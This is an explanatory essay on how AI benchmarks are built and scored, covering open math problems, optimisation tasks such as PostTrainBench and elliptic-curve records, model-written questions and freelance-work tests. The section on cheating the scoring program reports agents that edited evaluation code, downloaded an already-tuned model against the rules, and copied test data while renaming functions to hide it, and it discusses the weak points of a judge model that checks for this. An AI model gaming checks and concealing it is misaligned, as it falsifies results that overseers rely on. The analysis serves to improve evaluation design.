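FrontierMath Erdős keeps problems on its list after they are solved, but later models may have the solutions in their training data. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest comparing all models on the problems that were still open when the newest model's training data ended. For a model trained after October, that leaves 51 of the 68 problems. People and AI solved a quarter of the list in about two months. If the same share of the remaining problems were solved every two months, half the list would be solved in about five months. The pace could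 slow as the easier problems run out, or increase as models improve.

The raw supply of unsolved problems is much larger. Bloom's site had 652 open problems in August, only 44 fewer than at the start of the year, partly because he had added new ones. OpenAI's model left more than 3,600 of its 4,000 problems without a published result. Other lists are shorter. One has 78 problems in computational geometry. Researchers have solved 17 of them, and as of August none of those solutions had been credited to AI. Some of the most famous problems are being solved too. Only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems had a solution at the start of 2026. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that two more have been solved with the help of AI, including the Riemann hypothesis, leaving four unsolved.

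In the October results, OpenAI's model failed on about nine-tenths of the problems it tried, and most of Bloom's list was still open. That doesn't support the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki's prediction in August that about 99% of current questions would be solved by the end of the year. Mathematicians will also keep adding to the supply of unsolved problems, and solutions often suggest new ones.

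Good test items are much scarcer than open problems. Bloom judged about a tenth of the open Erdős problems suitable, and FrontierMath: Open Problems has only 50 problems after months of asking mathematicians for contributions. Both tests rely on years of failed human effort as evidence that a problem is hard, and that evidence may become rarer. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because AI can now solve them. If others stop too, test-builders will have less reason to believe that anyone has tried hard to solve a new open problem.

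## Tasks scored by an objective function

Some tasks have no single correct answer, so a program scores each valid answer using an objective function, a rule for computing a number that measures quality. For example, it might score a delivery route by its length or a program by its running time. An open problem, by contrast, earns a model credit only for a full solution. The question writer has to know how to measure quality but not what the best answer is, so someone who would be very bad at the task can still write it.

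### A delivery route with a score

Suppose a van leaves a depot, visits four customers and returns. The streets form a grid, so the distance between two places is the number of blocks east or west plus the number north or south. The depot is at the south-west corner of a district six blocks wide and four blocks high. Three customers are at the other corners and the fourth is in the centre. The scoring program checks that the route includes every customer, then adds up the distances.

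The author can turn the length into a percentage by choosing two reference points. One is a baseline, here the length of the route if the driver visits the customers in the order they phoned, which is 36 blocks. The other is a lower bound, a length that no route can beat. The van has to reach the eastern edge and come back, and also the northern edge and come back, which takes at least 2 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 20 blocks. The score is the share of that distance saved:

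Score = (baseline − route length) ÷ (baseline − lower bound)

| Order of visits | Length in blocks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| South-east, north-west, centre, north-east (baseline) | 36 | 0% |
| Centre, north-east, south-east, north-west | 28 | 50% |
| Centre, south-east, north-east, north-west | 24 | 75% |

Ignoring direction, there are only 12 possible routes, and checking them all shows that the shortest is 24 blocks. The best possible score is therefore 75%. An author who knew only the lower bound would think there were 25 points of headroom, when there were none. The score also depends on the baseline. If the author had used the 28-block route as the baseline, the shortest route would score only 50%.

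With 20 customers there are more than 10¹⁸ routes. Good software can solve many problems of that size exactly, but with more customers and awkward extra rules, often nobody knows the optimum. The author then has to use a bound or the best known result instead.

### Programming contests without a right answer

AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs contests of this kind 10 to 18 times a year, each with about 1,000 participants. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) turned 40 of the contest problems into a test for AI models, with a set of 10 for cheaper runs. In one problem, the contestant writes a program that takes a long list of parcels, chooses a fixed number of them, and plans a short route that picks up each parcel before delivering it. The program has two seconds for each list. Contestants had about four hours in the short contests and one to two weeks in the long ones.

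A route length can't sensibly be averaged with a factory-planning score, so ALE-Bench ranks each model's score against those of the human contestants and converts the rank to a "performance" number, usually between 0 and 3,500. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average of the models tested without a special harness, at 1,044, compared with 1,260 for humans. o3 reached 1,600 on 5% of the problems, while people reached it 24% of the time.

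On AtCoder's official rating, however, o3 scored higher than the average person, with 1,456 against 1,414. This rating rewards people for their best results to encourage them to take risks. The same contest results can therefore put o3 above or below the average contestant, depending on how one combines them. Imajuku and colleagues recommend the plain average because one exceptional result can inflate a model's rating. All these figures date from mid-2025 and are weak evidence about current models.

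Imajuku and colleagues argue that the test will stay informative even after models beat the best people, because scores can keep rising. This is true of the raw scores, but less so of the performance number, because a model that beats the human winner by 1% and one that wins by 30% both rank first. Telling them apart would require comparing their raw scores or ranking the models against each other.

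In AlgoTune, another test from 2025, models must speed up general-purpose numerical programs. Speed-up is usually measured as the old running time divided by the new one, but averaging these ratios can be misleading. If a model makes one of ten programs 100 times faster and leaves the other nine unchanged, the average speed-up is 10.9. But if each program originally took a minute, running all ten now takes just over nine minutes instead of ten, an overall speed-up of only 1.11. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the AlgoTune results as moderate speed-ups without any new algorithms.

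### Training a model in ten hours

PostTrainBench tests how well an AI agent can do part of an AI developer's job. The agent gets a small base model, trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, and must raise the model's score on a given test. The agent has ten hours on one H100 chip and can search the web, collect data and choose any training method. Each of the four base models is paired with each of the seven tests, which gives 28 tasks. The tests include the AIME, GPQA and BFCL, the last of which measures whether a model can call software functions correctly.

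The human comparison is the official version of each model, which its developer trained to follow instructions. Rank and colleagues use it to set the weight of each test:

Weight of a test ∝ 1 ÷ (official model's score − base model's score)

The official models score 83.5 points more than the base models on BFCL, but only 27.5 points more on the AIME. Closing the whole gap on any one test adds the same amount to the final score, about 6.2 points, so a point on the AIME counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL.

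The base models scored 7.5% overall, and the official versions scored 51.1%. The best agent in the March 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%, closing about 36% of the gap. Later agents have done much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol raised that model's score from 4.5% to 36.5%, closing 79% of the gap to the official version's 44.8%.

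Agents can exceed the official score. GPT-5.6 Sol got Qwen3-4B to 93.5% on BFCL, where the official version scores 84%. This doesn't mean that the agent is better than the developer's engineers. They had far more computing power but wanted a model that was good at many things, whereas the agent had to improve only one test score at a time.

The first gains are also much easier than the later ones. Random guessing on GPQA should score 25%, but the base models average only 8.5% because they often don't give their answer in the required format. A model that learned the format and guessed at random would close 60% of the gap without learning any science. The models that Opus 4.6 trained averaged 25.5%. Across all seven tests, showing the untrained models a few worked examples raises their score to 18.1%, a gain about two-thirds as large as the one Opus 4.6 achieved with training.

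### More time, better scores

An agent that can measure its own progress can usually improve its score by working longer. On PostTrainBench, agents reached about 10–12% after one hour. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten hours.

Run length can change a comparison between models a lot. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs in which models tried to improve the training of a small language model. The score is the share of the gap between a starting point and the human record that a model closes. Claude Fable 5 closed 82% in 8.7 days, and Claude Opus 5 closed 54% in 2.9 days. After 24 hours, their results work out to about 41% and 36%, so most of Fable's lead came after the first day, in a run three times as long as Opus's.

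Scores also depend on the harness. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% on PostTrainBench with OpenAI's own harness but 7.7% with an open-source one, barely more than the untrained models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that have raised PostTrainBench scores by organising the agent's work better, for example by recording what it learned from each attempt. A fixed time limit makes the comparison fairer, but a different limit or harness might produce a different ranking.

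Nobody has to pay an expert to work out the answers, but running the test can be expensive. Renting the chips for all 28 PostTrainBench tasks costs up to $840, and Opus 4.6 adds $600 to $750 in model fees. OpenRSI, a project building much larger tasks of this kind, lists three that need between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run. At the rental prices Rank and colleagues assume, each run would cost roughly $15,000 to $63,000.

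### Records for elliptic curves

Mathematicians kept score this way long before anyone used it to test AI. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B, and mathematicians look for its rational points, where x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. On y² = x³ + 1, for example, x = 2 gives y = 3. Drawing lines through known points produces new ones. On some curves this yields infinitely many points from one starting point, while others need several independent starting points. Bischoff explains in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that a curve's rank is the number of independent starting points it needs. People compete to find curves with the highest rank.

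An elliptic curve of high rank is hard to find but easy to check. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* requires the coefficients of a curve and the x-coordinates of 30 points. A program works out the y-coordinates, confirms that they are rational and checks that the points are independent. This proves that the rank is at least 30 but doesn't rule out a 31st independent point, which is why record ranks are listed as "at least" a given number.

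| Rank at least | Date | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | August 2024 | Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| 30 | 20 August 2026 | Claude, with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell |
| 31 | 23 August 2026 | Claude, with Alpöge and Howell |
| 32 | By 17 October 2026 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

The August 2026 curves came from an unreleased Anthropic model. Bischoff reports that the prompt was fairly simple, although Alpöge and Howell know the subject well. In announcing the October curve, theHigherGeometer (2026) credits three people and doesn't mention AI. Anyone can check the claimed rank, because *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists all 32 points.

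Before these records, raising the highest known rank from 28 to 29 had taken 18 years. According to Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024), the searchers found both the rank-28 and rank-29 curves using the same mathematical surface. It supplies a family of curves that nearly all have rank at least 17, and the rank-29 curve has 12 more independent points. The record then rose by three in about two months of 2026, although someone watching it in 2023 might have concluded that 28 was close to the limit.

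Rank is a very coarse score because a search that just misses a new record earns no credit. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302*, the entry for the rank-31 curve, shows that the site also compares curves of the same rank by several measures of size. Smaller is better, so people can make progress without reaching a new rank.

FrontierMath: Open Problems included the search for a curve of rank 30 as a yes-or-no problem. Epoch AI marked it as solved in August, which ended its use as a test. With the highest rank found as the score, the same search went on to 31 and 32. Nobody knows whether it can continue forever, because mathematicians have not settled whether ranks have a limit.

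### Whether the difficulty can run out

Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, says that optimisation tests will "in some sense" always be relevant, because there will always be questions about how to use resources well. This is a good argument that such tasks will remain useful, but not that any particular task will remain hard. For example, no model can find a van route shorter than 24 blocks, so that task will no longer distinguish between models once they all find a 24-block route.

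Scores become less informative even before that. Suppose one model's routes are 2% longer than the optimum and another's are only 1% longer. The second model has halved the excess length, but if results vary by 1% from run to run, a single run can't reliably show which model is better. The author has to pay for many more runs to measure a smaller difference.

When the optimum is unknown, it is hard to tell whether a task still has better solutions. Players of TIS-100, a game about programming a tiny imaginary computer, have spent ten years improving their solutions on a public leaderboard. Each solution is scored on running time, number of processors and number of instructions, and improving one score can worsen another. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) gave 16 models between 10 and 45 minutes per puzzle, without access to the leaderboard. The models found 133 new best trade-offs between these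 scores on 18 of the 55 puzzles, and players improved on most of the models' programs within days. On the other 37 puzzles, players may already have found all the best trade-offs, or the models may have missed some.

Even experts can be wrong about how far a method can be improved. The Fourier transform converts N samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of N frequencies. Since 1965 the fast Fourier transform has done this in about N log N operations, and nobody knew whether the logarithm was necessary. In October 2026 OpenAI published a slightly faster method, though *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) calls it faster only in a "VERY theoretical sense". On 24 November OpenAI proved that about N√(log N) operations are enough and that no method can do substantially better.

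*The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that this result counts only operations that add two numbers after multiplying each by a constant. When N is one million, the logarithm is roughly 20, and N√(log N) is less than a quarter of N log N. The new method could therefore reduce the number of operations by at most a factor of four or five. In practice it will probably save no time for now, because real programs spend much of their time moving data, which the count excludes. A test that scored methods by operation count would have had room for improvement that a test of running time might never have revealed.

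The same October release included a method for multiplying whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, writes that most experts had believed n log n was the best possible. A test that used n log n as its limit would have given full marks to the older n log n method.

Experts can also overestimate the best possible score. The standard method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers (matrices) takes about n³ steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent could be reduced to 2. OpenAI has now proved that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4. On a scale from 3 down to the supposed limit of 2, the best possible score is therefore 75%, the same as for the van. Most of the search for a faster Fourier transform is also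 over, at least when the score is the number of operations.

### Cheating the scoring program

A solver can also raise its score by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. If the program for the van adds up the distances but doesn't check that the route includes every customer, the van can get the best score by staying at the depot, for a total distance of zero. The lower bound would expose this mistake, because no real route can be shorter than 20 blocks. But the bound must be proven. If someone had treated n log n as a hard limit, the new method for multiplying whole numbers would have looked like cheating.

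In early trials of PostTrainBench, an agent using OpenAI's Codex edited the code of the evaluation software to inflate its scores. Claude broke the rules by downloading a model that already followed instructions instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues changed the agents' instructions and added a second AI model that inspects each run for cheating. Any run it flags gets the base model's score.

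These repairs only partly solved the problem. When Rank and colleagues tested more agents, the judge raised 23 flags across five agents for training on test material. Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the study and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names, apparently to hide where they came from. Rank and colleagues warn that the judge may miss some cheating and flag some honest runs.

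The penalty is also weak, because an agent whose training has failed will get about the base model's score anyway and so loses nothing by cheating. Kimi K2.5, for example, submitted an official model after its own attempts had produced only garbage. If flagged runs scored less than the base model, an agent would do better to accept an honest failure than to cheat, much as First Proof's negative marks make it better to withhold a bad proof.

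A more reliable defence against edited code is to do the final scoring with a clean copy of the scoring program, on a computer the agent can't reach. This wouldn't stop an agent from training on the test questions, which are easy to download for several of PostTrainBench's tests. That is less of a problem for ALE-Bench because it runs each final program on inputs the model hasn't seen. A model can memorise a good method for planning routes, but it still has to produce a program that works on a new list of parcels.

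## Questions written by models

Models can help make a test by doing laborious work for a human author, writing questions that people then check, or writing questions that no person can fully check. A model-written question usually costs far less than an expert's, but it may be incorrect or too easy, or it may favour the model that wrote it.

### Helping a human author

In Epoch AI's Erdős test, a mathematician chose the problems and a model translated some of them into Lean. Software tests involve even more routine work, because each task needs a working copy of a program and everything it depends on. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) uses AI agents for this work. A researcher describes the kind of task they want, where to look for examples and how to grade them. The agents then find candidates, build each one and run it in a fresh environment. Finding and building a task takes 36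 minutes and costs $0.79 on average.

A task can run perfectly and still be bad, for example because it gives credit for a wrong answer. If the task is to fix a bug, the grading program might accept any change that stops the crash, including one that deletes the whole feature. Bouzenia and Pradel say that someone still has to check that a task is valid, beyond checking that it runs. If a specialist paid $100 an hour spent ten minutes on each task, the check would cost about $17, or 20 times as much as building the task.

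### Writing questions for people to check

When a model also writes the questions and answers, some answers are wrong and many questions are too easy. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems by giving the model that writes the questions an advantage over the models being tested. GPT-4 writes history questions with access to the relevant Wikipedia articles, while the tested models answer from memory. For mathematics, GPT-4 writes a Python program that computes the answer, and the tested models answer without one.

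The software also looks for topics that are hard for models. GPT-4 proposes five topics, such as important events in the Second World War, and writes 50 questions on each. Another model answers them, and GPT-4 gets that model's scores before proposing the next five topics. After eight rounds, the software picks the topic that best combines a high error rate for the best model, a wide spread of scores, and a ranking of models that one would not have predicted from older tests. A run costs about $15.

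The best model got 44% of the resulting history questions wrong, compared with 10% of human-written ones. When the questions were written without feedback from earlier rounds, it got 26% wrong. The method did not work for multilingual questions, where the best model got 11% wrong, compared with 61% on the human-written test.

Crowd workers found errors in 5% of AutoBencher's questions, but the true rate may be higher. Both science questions that Li and colleagues print as examples have problems. One asks for a carbon ratio "below normal", which hardly makes sense without the source article. The other asks what happened to ammonoids, an extinct group of sea animals, during the Permian extinction, but the stored answer describes an event from 10 million years earlier.

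*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) generates questions from documents the user supplies, so a hospital could make a test from its own guidelines. People judged about 85% of the questions valid, and the rest would need to be repaired or thrown away. For less than $15, the system also made new questions that ranked models in the same order as MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

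In another version of the paper, Shashidhar and colleagues compared 86 models on new questions and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and found correlations between 0.91 and 0.99. But the largest model was about a thousand times the size of the smallest, and almost any sensible test would rank the large models above the tiny ones. Close agreement also means that the new test adds little information about the models, although fresh questions do help against contamination.

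### Asking for difficulty and selecting for it

A builder can also tell a model how hard to make the questions. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave models quotas for five levels of difficulty and collected 16,669 questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts. The questions were mostly easy. In English-language computer science, the models that answered them averaged between 85% and 91%, depending on which model had written the questions. Most of these models were small or fairly old, so the best current models would presumably score even higher.

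Automatic checks removed 11% of all questions, ranging from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for a Qwen3 model. Two people rated 146 questions, and at least one found a fatal flaw in five of them, or 3.4%. Either the software removed many sound questions or the raters missed some flaws. The second is quite possible, because the raters agreed very poorly about which questions were ambiguous.

Models that wrote more broken questions also tended to write questions that were worse at distinguishing strong models from weak ones, even after the broken questions were removed. Zheng and colleagues suspect that many question sets look hard because they are ambiguous. A low average score is therefore a poor guide to which model writes the best tests.

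Selecting questions by how well they separate models works better than selecting the ones that most models fail. If five of ten models solve a question, it separates 25 of the 45 possible pairs. If one model solves it, it separates nine pairs, and if none does, it separates none and may well be broken. *SSP-Bench* (2026) gives separation the most weight, ahead of difficulty and variety, when choosing from a pool of generated questions.

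Generated tests can do well by this standard. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) compares them with existing tests in three subjects. In machine learning and corporate finance, the generated tests ranked first at separating models and second in difficulty. In personal finance, those ranks were reversed. The generated tests also covered areas of machine learning for which Humanity's Last Exam has few or no questions.

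### Questions that suit their author

A model may do unusually well on questions it wrote itself. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied this with translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language in several less widely used languages, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each text graded its translations. Averaged over four languages, each model ranked itself first.

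Writing the questions and grading the answers both contributed to a model's advantage on its own test. The table shows how many places higher a model ranked among the three models on its own test than on the other two models' tests.

| Model | Author also grades | Independent program grades |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.26 | 0.12 |

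An independent grader removed most of Claude's advantage but little of GPT-4.1's, so changing the grader isn't always enough. Xu and colleagues found that each model's texts resembled one another, even on unrelated topics. In Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini's texts kept repeating phrases, and a model translated its own repetitive texts better than other models did. Choosing a more varied set of texts reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

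The effect may be smaller for English questions. Xu and colleagues chose these languages partly because all three models translate common languages almost perfectly, which makes any bias hard to measure. *Silencer* (2025) reports that models generally did better on tests they had generated themselves, in both tasks it examined. But in Zheng and colleagues' English computer science test, the advantage was small for most companies' models and sometimes negative. GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on questions by GPT models than on other questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.1 points lower on its own questions.

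Such gaps reflect question difficulty as well as favouritism, because a model that writes harder questions will also score lower on them. The simplest remedy is to ignore each model's results on its own questions. Other models from the same company may still have an advantage.

### When nobody can check the whole answer

People can check a history question against an article, but few could check a long proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. The method that Marro and colleagues propose for such cases, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, works as follows:

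1. A model writes a question and its own answer.
2. Every other model looks for a fault in them. It can claim that the answer is wrong, that the question is ambiguous or otherwise ill-posed, or that the answer is too obscure to check. If one claim stands, the question is out.
3. Every other model answers the surviving question.
4. The question's author either accepts each answer or points to a specific error.
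5. The author and the answerer may debate the alleged error, for up to five turns each. The remaining models then vote on it. A unanimous vote is final, and otherwise a person decides.

The author wins if the answerer gives up or if a challenge to the answer succeeds. Otherwise, the answerer wins. In UQ, models also screen answers, but people make the final check on the whole answer.

In one dispute, the answerer had confused two standard ways of measuring the size of a mathematical object. It admitted the mistake during the debate, and five of the six judges upheld the challenge. The sixth, GPT-3.5, voted for the answerer, although it wrote in its explanation that the challenge was valid. Because the vote was not unanimous, the dispute went to a person, who needed to know only what the two measures are called and could ignore the rest of the answer.

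### From wins and losses to scores

A model that answers easy questions shouldn't get the same credit as one that answers hard questions. Marro and colleagues therefore estimate the strength of the models and the difficulty of the questions together, using this formula:

P(success) = σ(β − α − δ), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

P(success) is the probability that the answerer wins. β is the answerer's strength, and α is the author's strength, meaning how hard its questions usually are for others. δ is how much harder this question is than the author's usual ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into 50%.

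Suppose an answerer has a β of 2, the author has an α of 1, and the question is a little easier than usual for that author, with a δ of −0.5. Then β − α − δ is 1.5, and the answerer has an 82% chance of winning. On a harder question by the same author, with a δ of 1, the total is zero and the chance falls to 50%. A weaker answerer with a β of 0 would have a 38% chance on the easier question.

Nobody knows these values beforehand, so a program looks for the ones that best fit all the recorded wins and losses, with a penalty for extreme values. Only the differences between values matter, since adding 1 to every α and every β would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The program therefore sets the average β to zero.

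An author's α depends on two skills, writing hard questions and spotting errors in the answers. If the author finds no error in an answer, the question may have been easy or the author may have missed a mistake, and we can't tell which from the results.

### Eight models and 352 questions

Marro and colleagues asked each of eight models to write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, with up to five attempts per area to produce a valid one. Of the 352 questions planned, 271 remained in the end. Seven other models answered each of these, giving 1,897 results. The answering models won 1,226 of them, and the models that wrote the questions won 671.

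People ruled on only 44 disputes over answers and 17 challenges to questions or to the question writers' own answers. The question writers had accepted 1,201 answers, and the judges were unanimous about most of the rest. Counting earlier trials and discarded questions, people ruled on 186 claims in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour each. They held master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including AI.

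At $100 an hour, the judging would have cost $9,000, and the models cost about $3,300. That is about $45 per surviving question, a fifth of what GPQA's questions cost.

The resulting scores for answering had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' scores in three mathematics competitions (1 would mean the same order). Scores fitted to four-fifths of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the results on the rest, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common result.

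### A wide gap between the models

The correlations with competition scores look strong, but the eight models fall into two very unequal groups. The last column of the table shows how many of each model's answers the stronger GPT-5.4 later judged correct.

| Model | Valid questions, out of 44 | AIME 2025 score | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 44 | 95.8% | 98.9% |
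| Gemini 3 Pro | 44 | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 89.2% | 96.7% |
| Phi-4 | 15 | 20.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 16.7% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 7.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8 | 5.8% | 15.7% |

A test that put the top four models above the bottom four, but ordered the models within each group at random, would have an average rank correlation of about 0.76 with the AIME. The observed correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 are only slightly higher, so they are good evidence that the method can separate strong models from weak ones, but weak evidence that it can rank the best models.

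The questions were also too easy for the top four models, which got nearly all of them right. The order of those four depends on a handful of answers, as on any saturated test. Newer models may well write harder questions, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Wrong answers that nobody challenges

A wrong answer can survive because nobody noticed the mistake. This is most likely at the fourth step, where the only critic is the question's author, which may be a weak model. If the author accepts a wrong answer, no person sees it.

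Marro and colleagues accept that their standard of correctness depends on the critics, and call this "a feature rather than a bug". Stronger critics can recheck the same questions later, and the scores can change as a result. That is an advantage over a test with a fixed answer key, but it doesn't help anyone who has to rely on the scores today.

They also looked for missed mistakes by comparing surviving answers to the same question. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. GPT-5.4 found a contradiction in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%). The rate was 14% to 19% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% for pairs from the top four models.

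This check can't find any mistake that both models made, because GPT-5.4 would have marked the wrong answer correct. Having human experts fully check a sample of the unchallenged answers would give better evidence, at least while people can still do so.

In a further check, GPT-5.4 agreed with between 88% and 96% of each model's critiques. The rate was 95% even for GPT-3.5, which answered only 16% of questions correctly. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. But the agreement rate doesn't show how often a critic missed an error rather than alleging one that wasn't there, and missed errors are the ones that let wrong answers survive.

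### Weak judges and self-serving authors

The method will stop working if people eventually can't follow even the narrow disputes. Marro and colleagues simulated this by replacing the human judges with each of the eight models in turn. The weak models ruled much as people had, and the rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.98 to 1.

The agreement on individual disputes is encouraging. The stable rankings are less impressive, because people decided only 61 claims in the main experiment, and most of the 1,897 results would have been the same whoever judged those claims. The human judges could also consult AI, so their rulings were not fully independent of the models' rulings.

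Self-preference is less of a problem here than in Xu's translation test. No model gets credit for answering its own questions, and neither the author nor the answerer votes on a dispute between them. But a model can still raise its α by asking about a subject it knows unusually well. Marro and colleagues sensibly warn against treating α as a general measure of ability. But if a new model could answer everything the others wrote, its β would show only that it was better than the rest, not by how much. The best remaining evidence would be its α, which measures how often the others failed its questions.

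### Whether a model can write questions it cannot solve

Weaker models could write a test that measures a stronger one if they can write questions beyond their own ability. Li and colleagues think that a model cannot do this without outside help. Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026) go further in *Ask-E*, arguing that writing a question at exactly the right difficulty takes all the skills needed to answer it, and more.

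In this test, a model acts as the author and can try four mathematics questions on two other models. It then writes a final question, and succeeds if exactly one of the two answers it correctly. The pairs came from 20 models, most of them small, and each author had 1,900 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best but succeeded only 44.9% of the time. It did worst when both models in the pair were strong, and its questions for those pairs were more often too easy.

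These results fit the argument but don't prove it. A model can write a hundred questions and a test-builder can keep those that separate other models, so no single question has to be the right difficulty. The setup also couldn't count a question as a success if it was too hard for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which supplied the reference answers. A question was usable only if Gemini gave the same answer three times. Fewer than 1% of attempts failed this check, which suggests that the question-writing models rarely wrote anything too hard for Gemini.

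Writing hard questions and answering them seem to be partly separate skills for models. Marro and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the two. Zheng and colleagues, who judged writers by how well their questions separated models, found 0.37. GPT-4o ranked higher as a writer than as an answerer, while Llama 4 Maverick ranked higher as an answerer. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on few models.

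AutoBencher provides more direct evidence. Every model tested, including GPT-4 models, got at least 44% of the history questions wrong. So GPT-4, with an article open, had apparently written many questions that it couldn't answer from memory. But the questions were hard because the models didn't have the article, and a test-taker with web access could look it up.

A model, like a human author, can also choose an answer first and build a question around it. For example, it could multiply two huge primes and ask for the factors of the product. The question would survive the critiques in Marro's method because the answer is easy to check, but all the other models would fail to solve it. The model that wrote it would gain a high α without being able to factor the number either. None of these experiments shows a model using this approach to write questions that require better reasoning than its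 own.

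## Paid work as test material

People who pay for work usually write a brief, hand over the files, and decide whether the result is good enough. A test-builder who obtains all of this can use the brief as the question, the files as its materials, and the result the customer accepted as the answer, without having to invent anything difficult. The price of the job might also serve as a measure of difficulty.

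OpenAI built the SWE-Lancer test from more than 1,400 software jobs on Upwork, a website where customers hire freelancers. The jobs paid $1 million in total, or about $700 each, according to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025). Automatic tests check the code a model writes. In some jobs, the model instead chooses between freelancers' proposals, and the correct answer is the one the real manager chose.

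In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) covered a much wider range of freelance work, including animation, architecture, product design and audio editing. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers and paid an average of $41 for each of 550 samples of finished work. That comes to about $22,550, or $94 for each of the 240 projects in the final test. The projects had originally cost $633 on average, so buying finished work was much cheaper than commissioning it, though the $94 excludes the cost of several rounds of reviewing and cleaning.

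### Real jobs and staged ones

Two other well-known tests use tasks that no customer ordered. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The price of each task is the estimated time multiplied by the median American wage for the occupation, not an amount anyone paid.

For Mercor's APEX-Agents, teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out 33 invented projects, spending five to ten days on each. One member of each team played the customer, and the others took roles such as partner and associate. The teams then wrote 480 tasks that a model has to do using the files they had produced.

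| Test | Origin of the tasks | Tasks | Average price | Grading | Best score at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Bought on Upwork | Over 1,400 | About $700 | Automatic | Under 50% |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly bought by customers | 240 | $633 | Three people | 2.5% |
| GDPval | Written by professionals | 1,320 | $391 (calculated) | Professionals | 47.6% |
| APEX-Agents | Written by professionals | 480 | None given | A model with a rubric | 24.0% |

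Some of the projects in the Remote Labor Index weren't bought either. Up to 40 came from outside the usual freelance jobs, and most of these were finished works that the researchers found online. The people who made them reported what their labour was worth.

The difference between real and staged tasks matters partly because the people who write staged tasks can adjust the difficulty, whereas a customer on Upwork has no reason to make a job hard for a particular model. Mercor let its writers try drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them. Those three models then scored between 18.3% and 18.4% on the finished test. The two best scores came from models outside that group, Gemini 3 Flash with 24.0% and GPT-5.2 with 23.0%. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 and might have scored higher anyway, but it is surprising that Flash outscored Pro, which is the more capable model. These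 scores are what one would expect if the writers had revised tasks until the three models failed.

### How far the scores have risen

GDPval is the closest to saturation. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) puts the best score in February at 74%, meaning the model's work beat or tied the professional's that often. Mercor's leaderboard page, *GDPval*, now lists a top score of 79.9% on the 220 public tasks.

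Gemini 4 Argon's 82.4% on APEX-Agents is probably not comparable with the earlier 24.0%, which is the share of tasks on which the model met every criterion. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* explains that the leaderboard now ranks models by the average share of criteria they meet, and on that measure the best score at release was 39.5%. Other people's results are even harder to compare. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) ran the tasks with its own harness and default reasoning settings, and warns against comparing its scores with the leaderboard's, which come from maximum reasoning and newer software.

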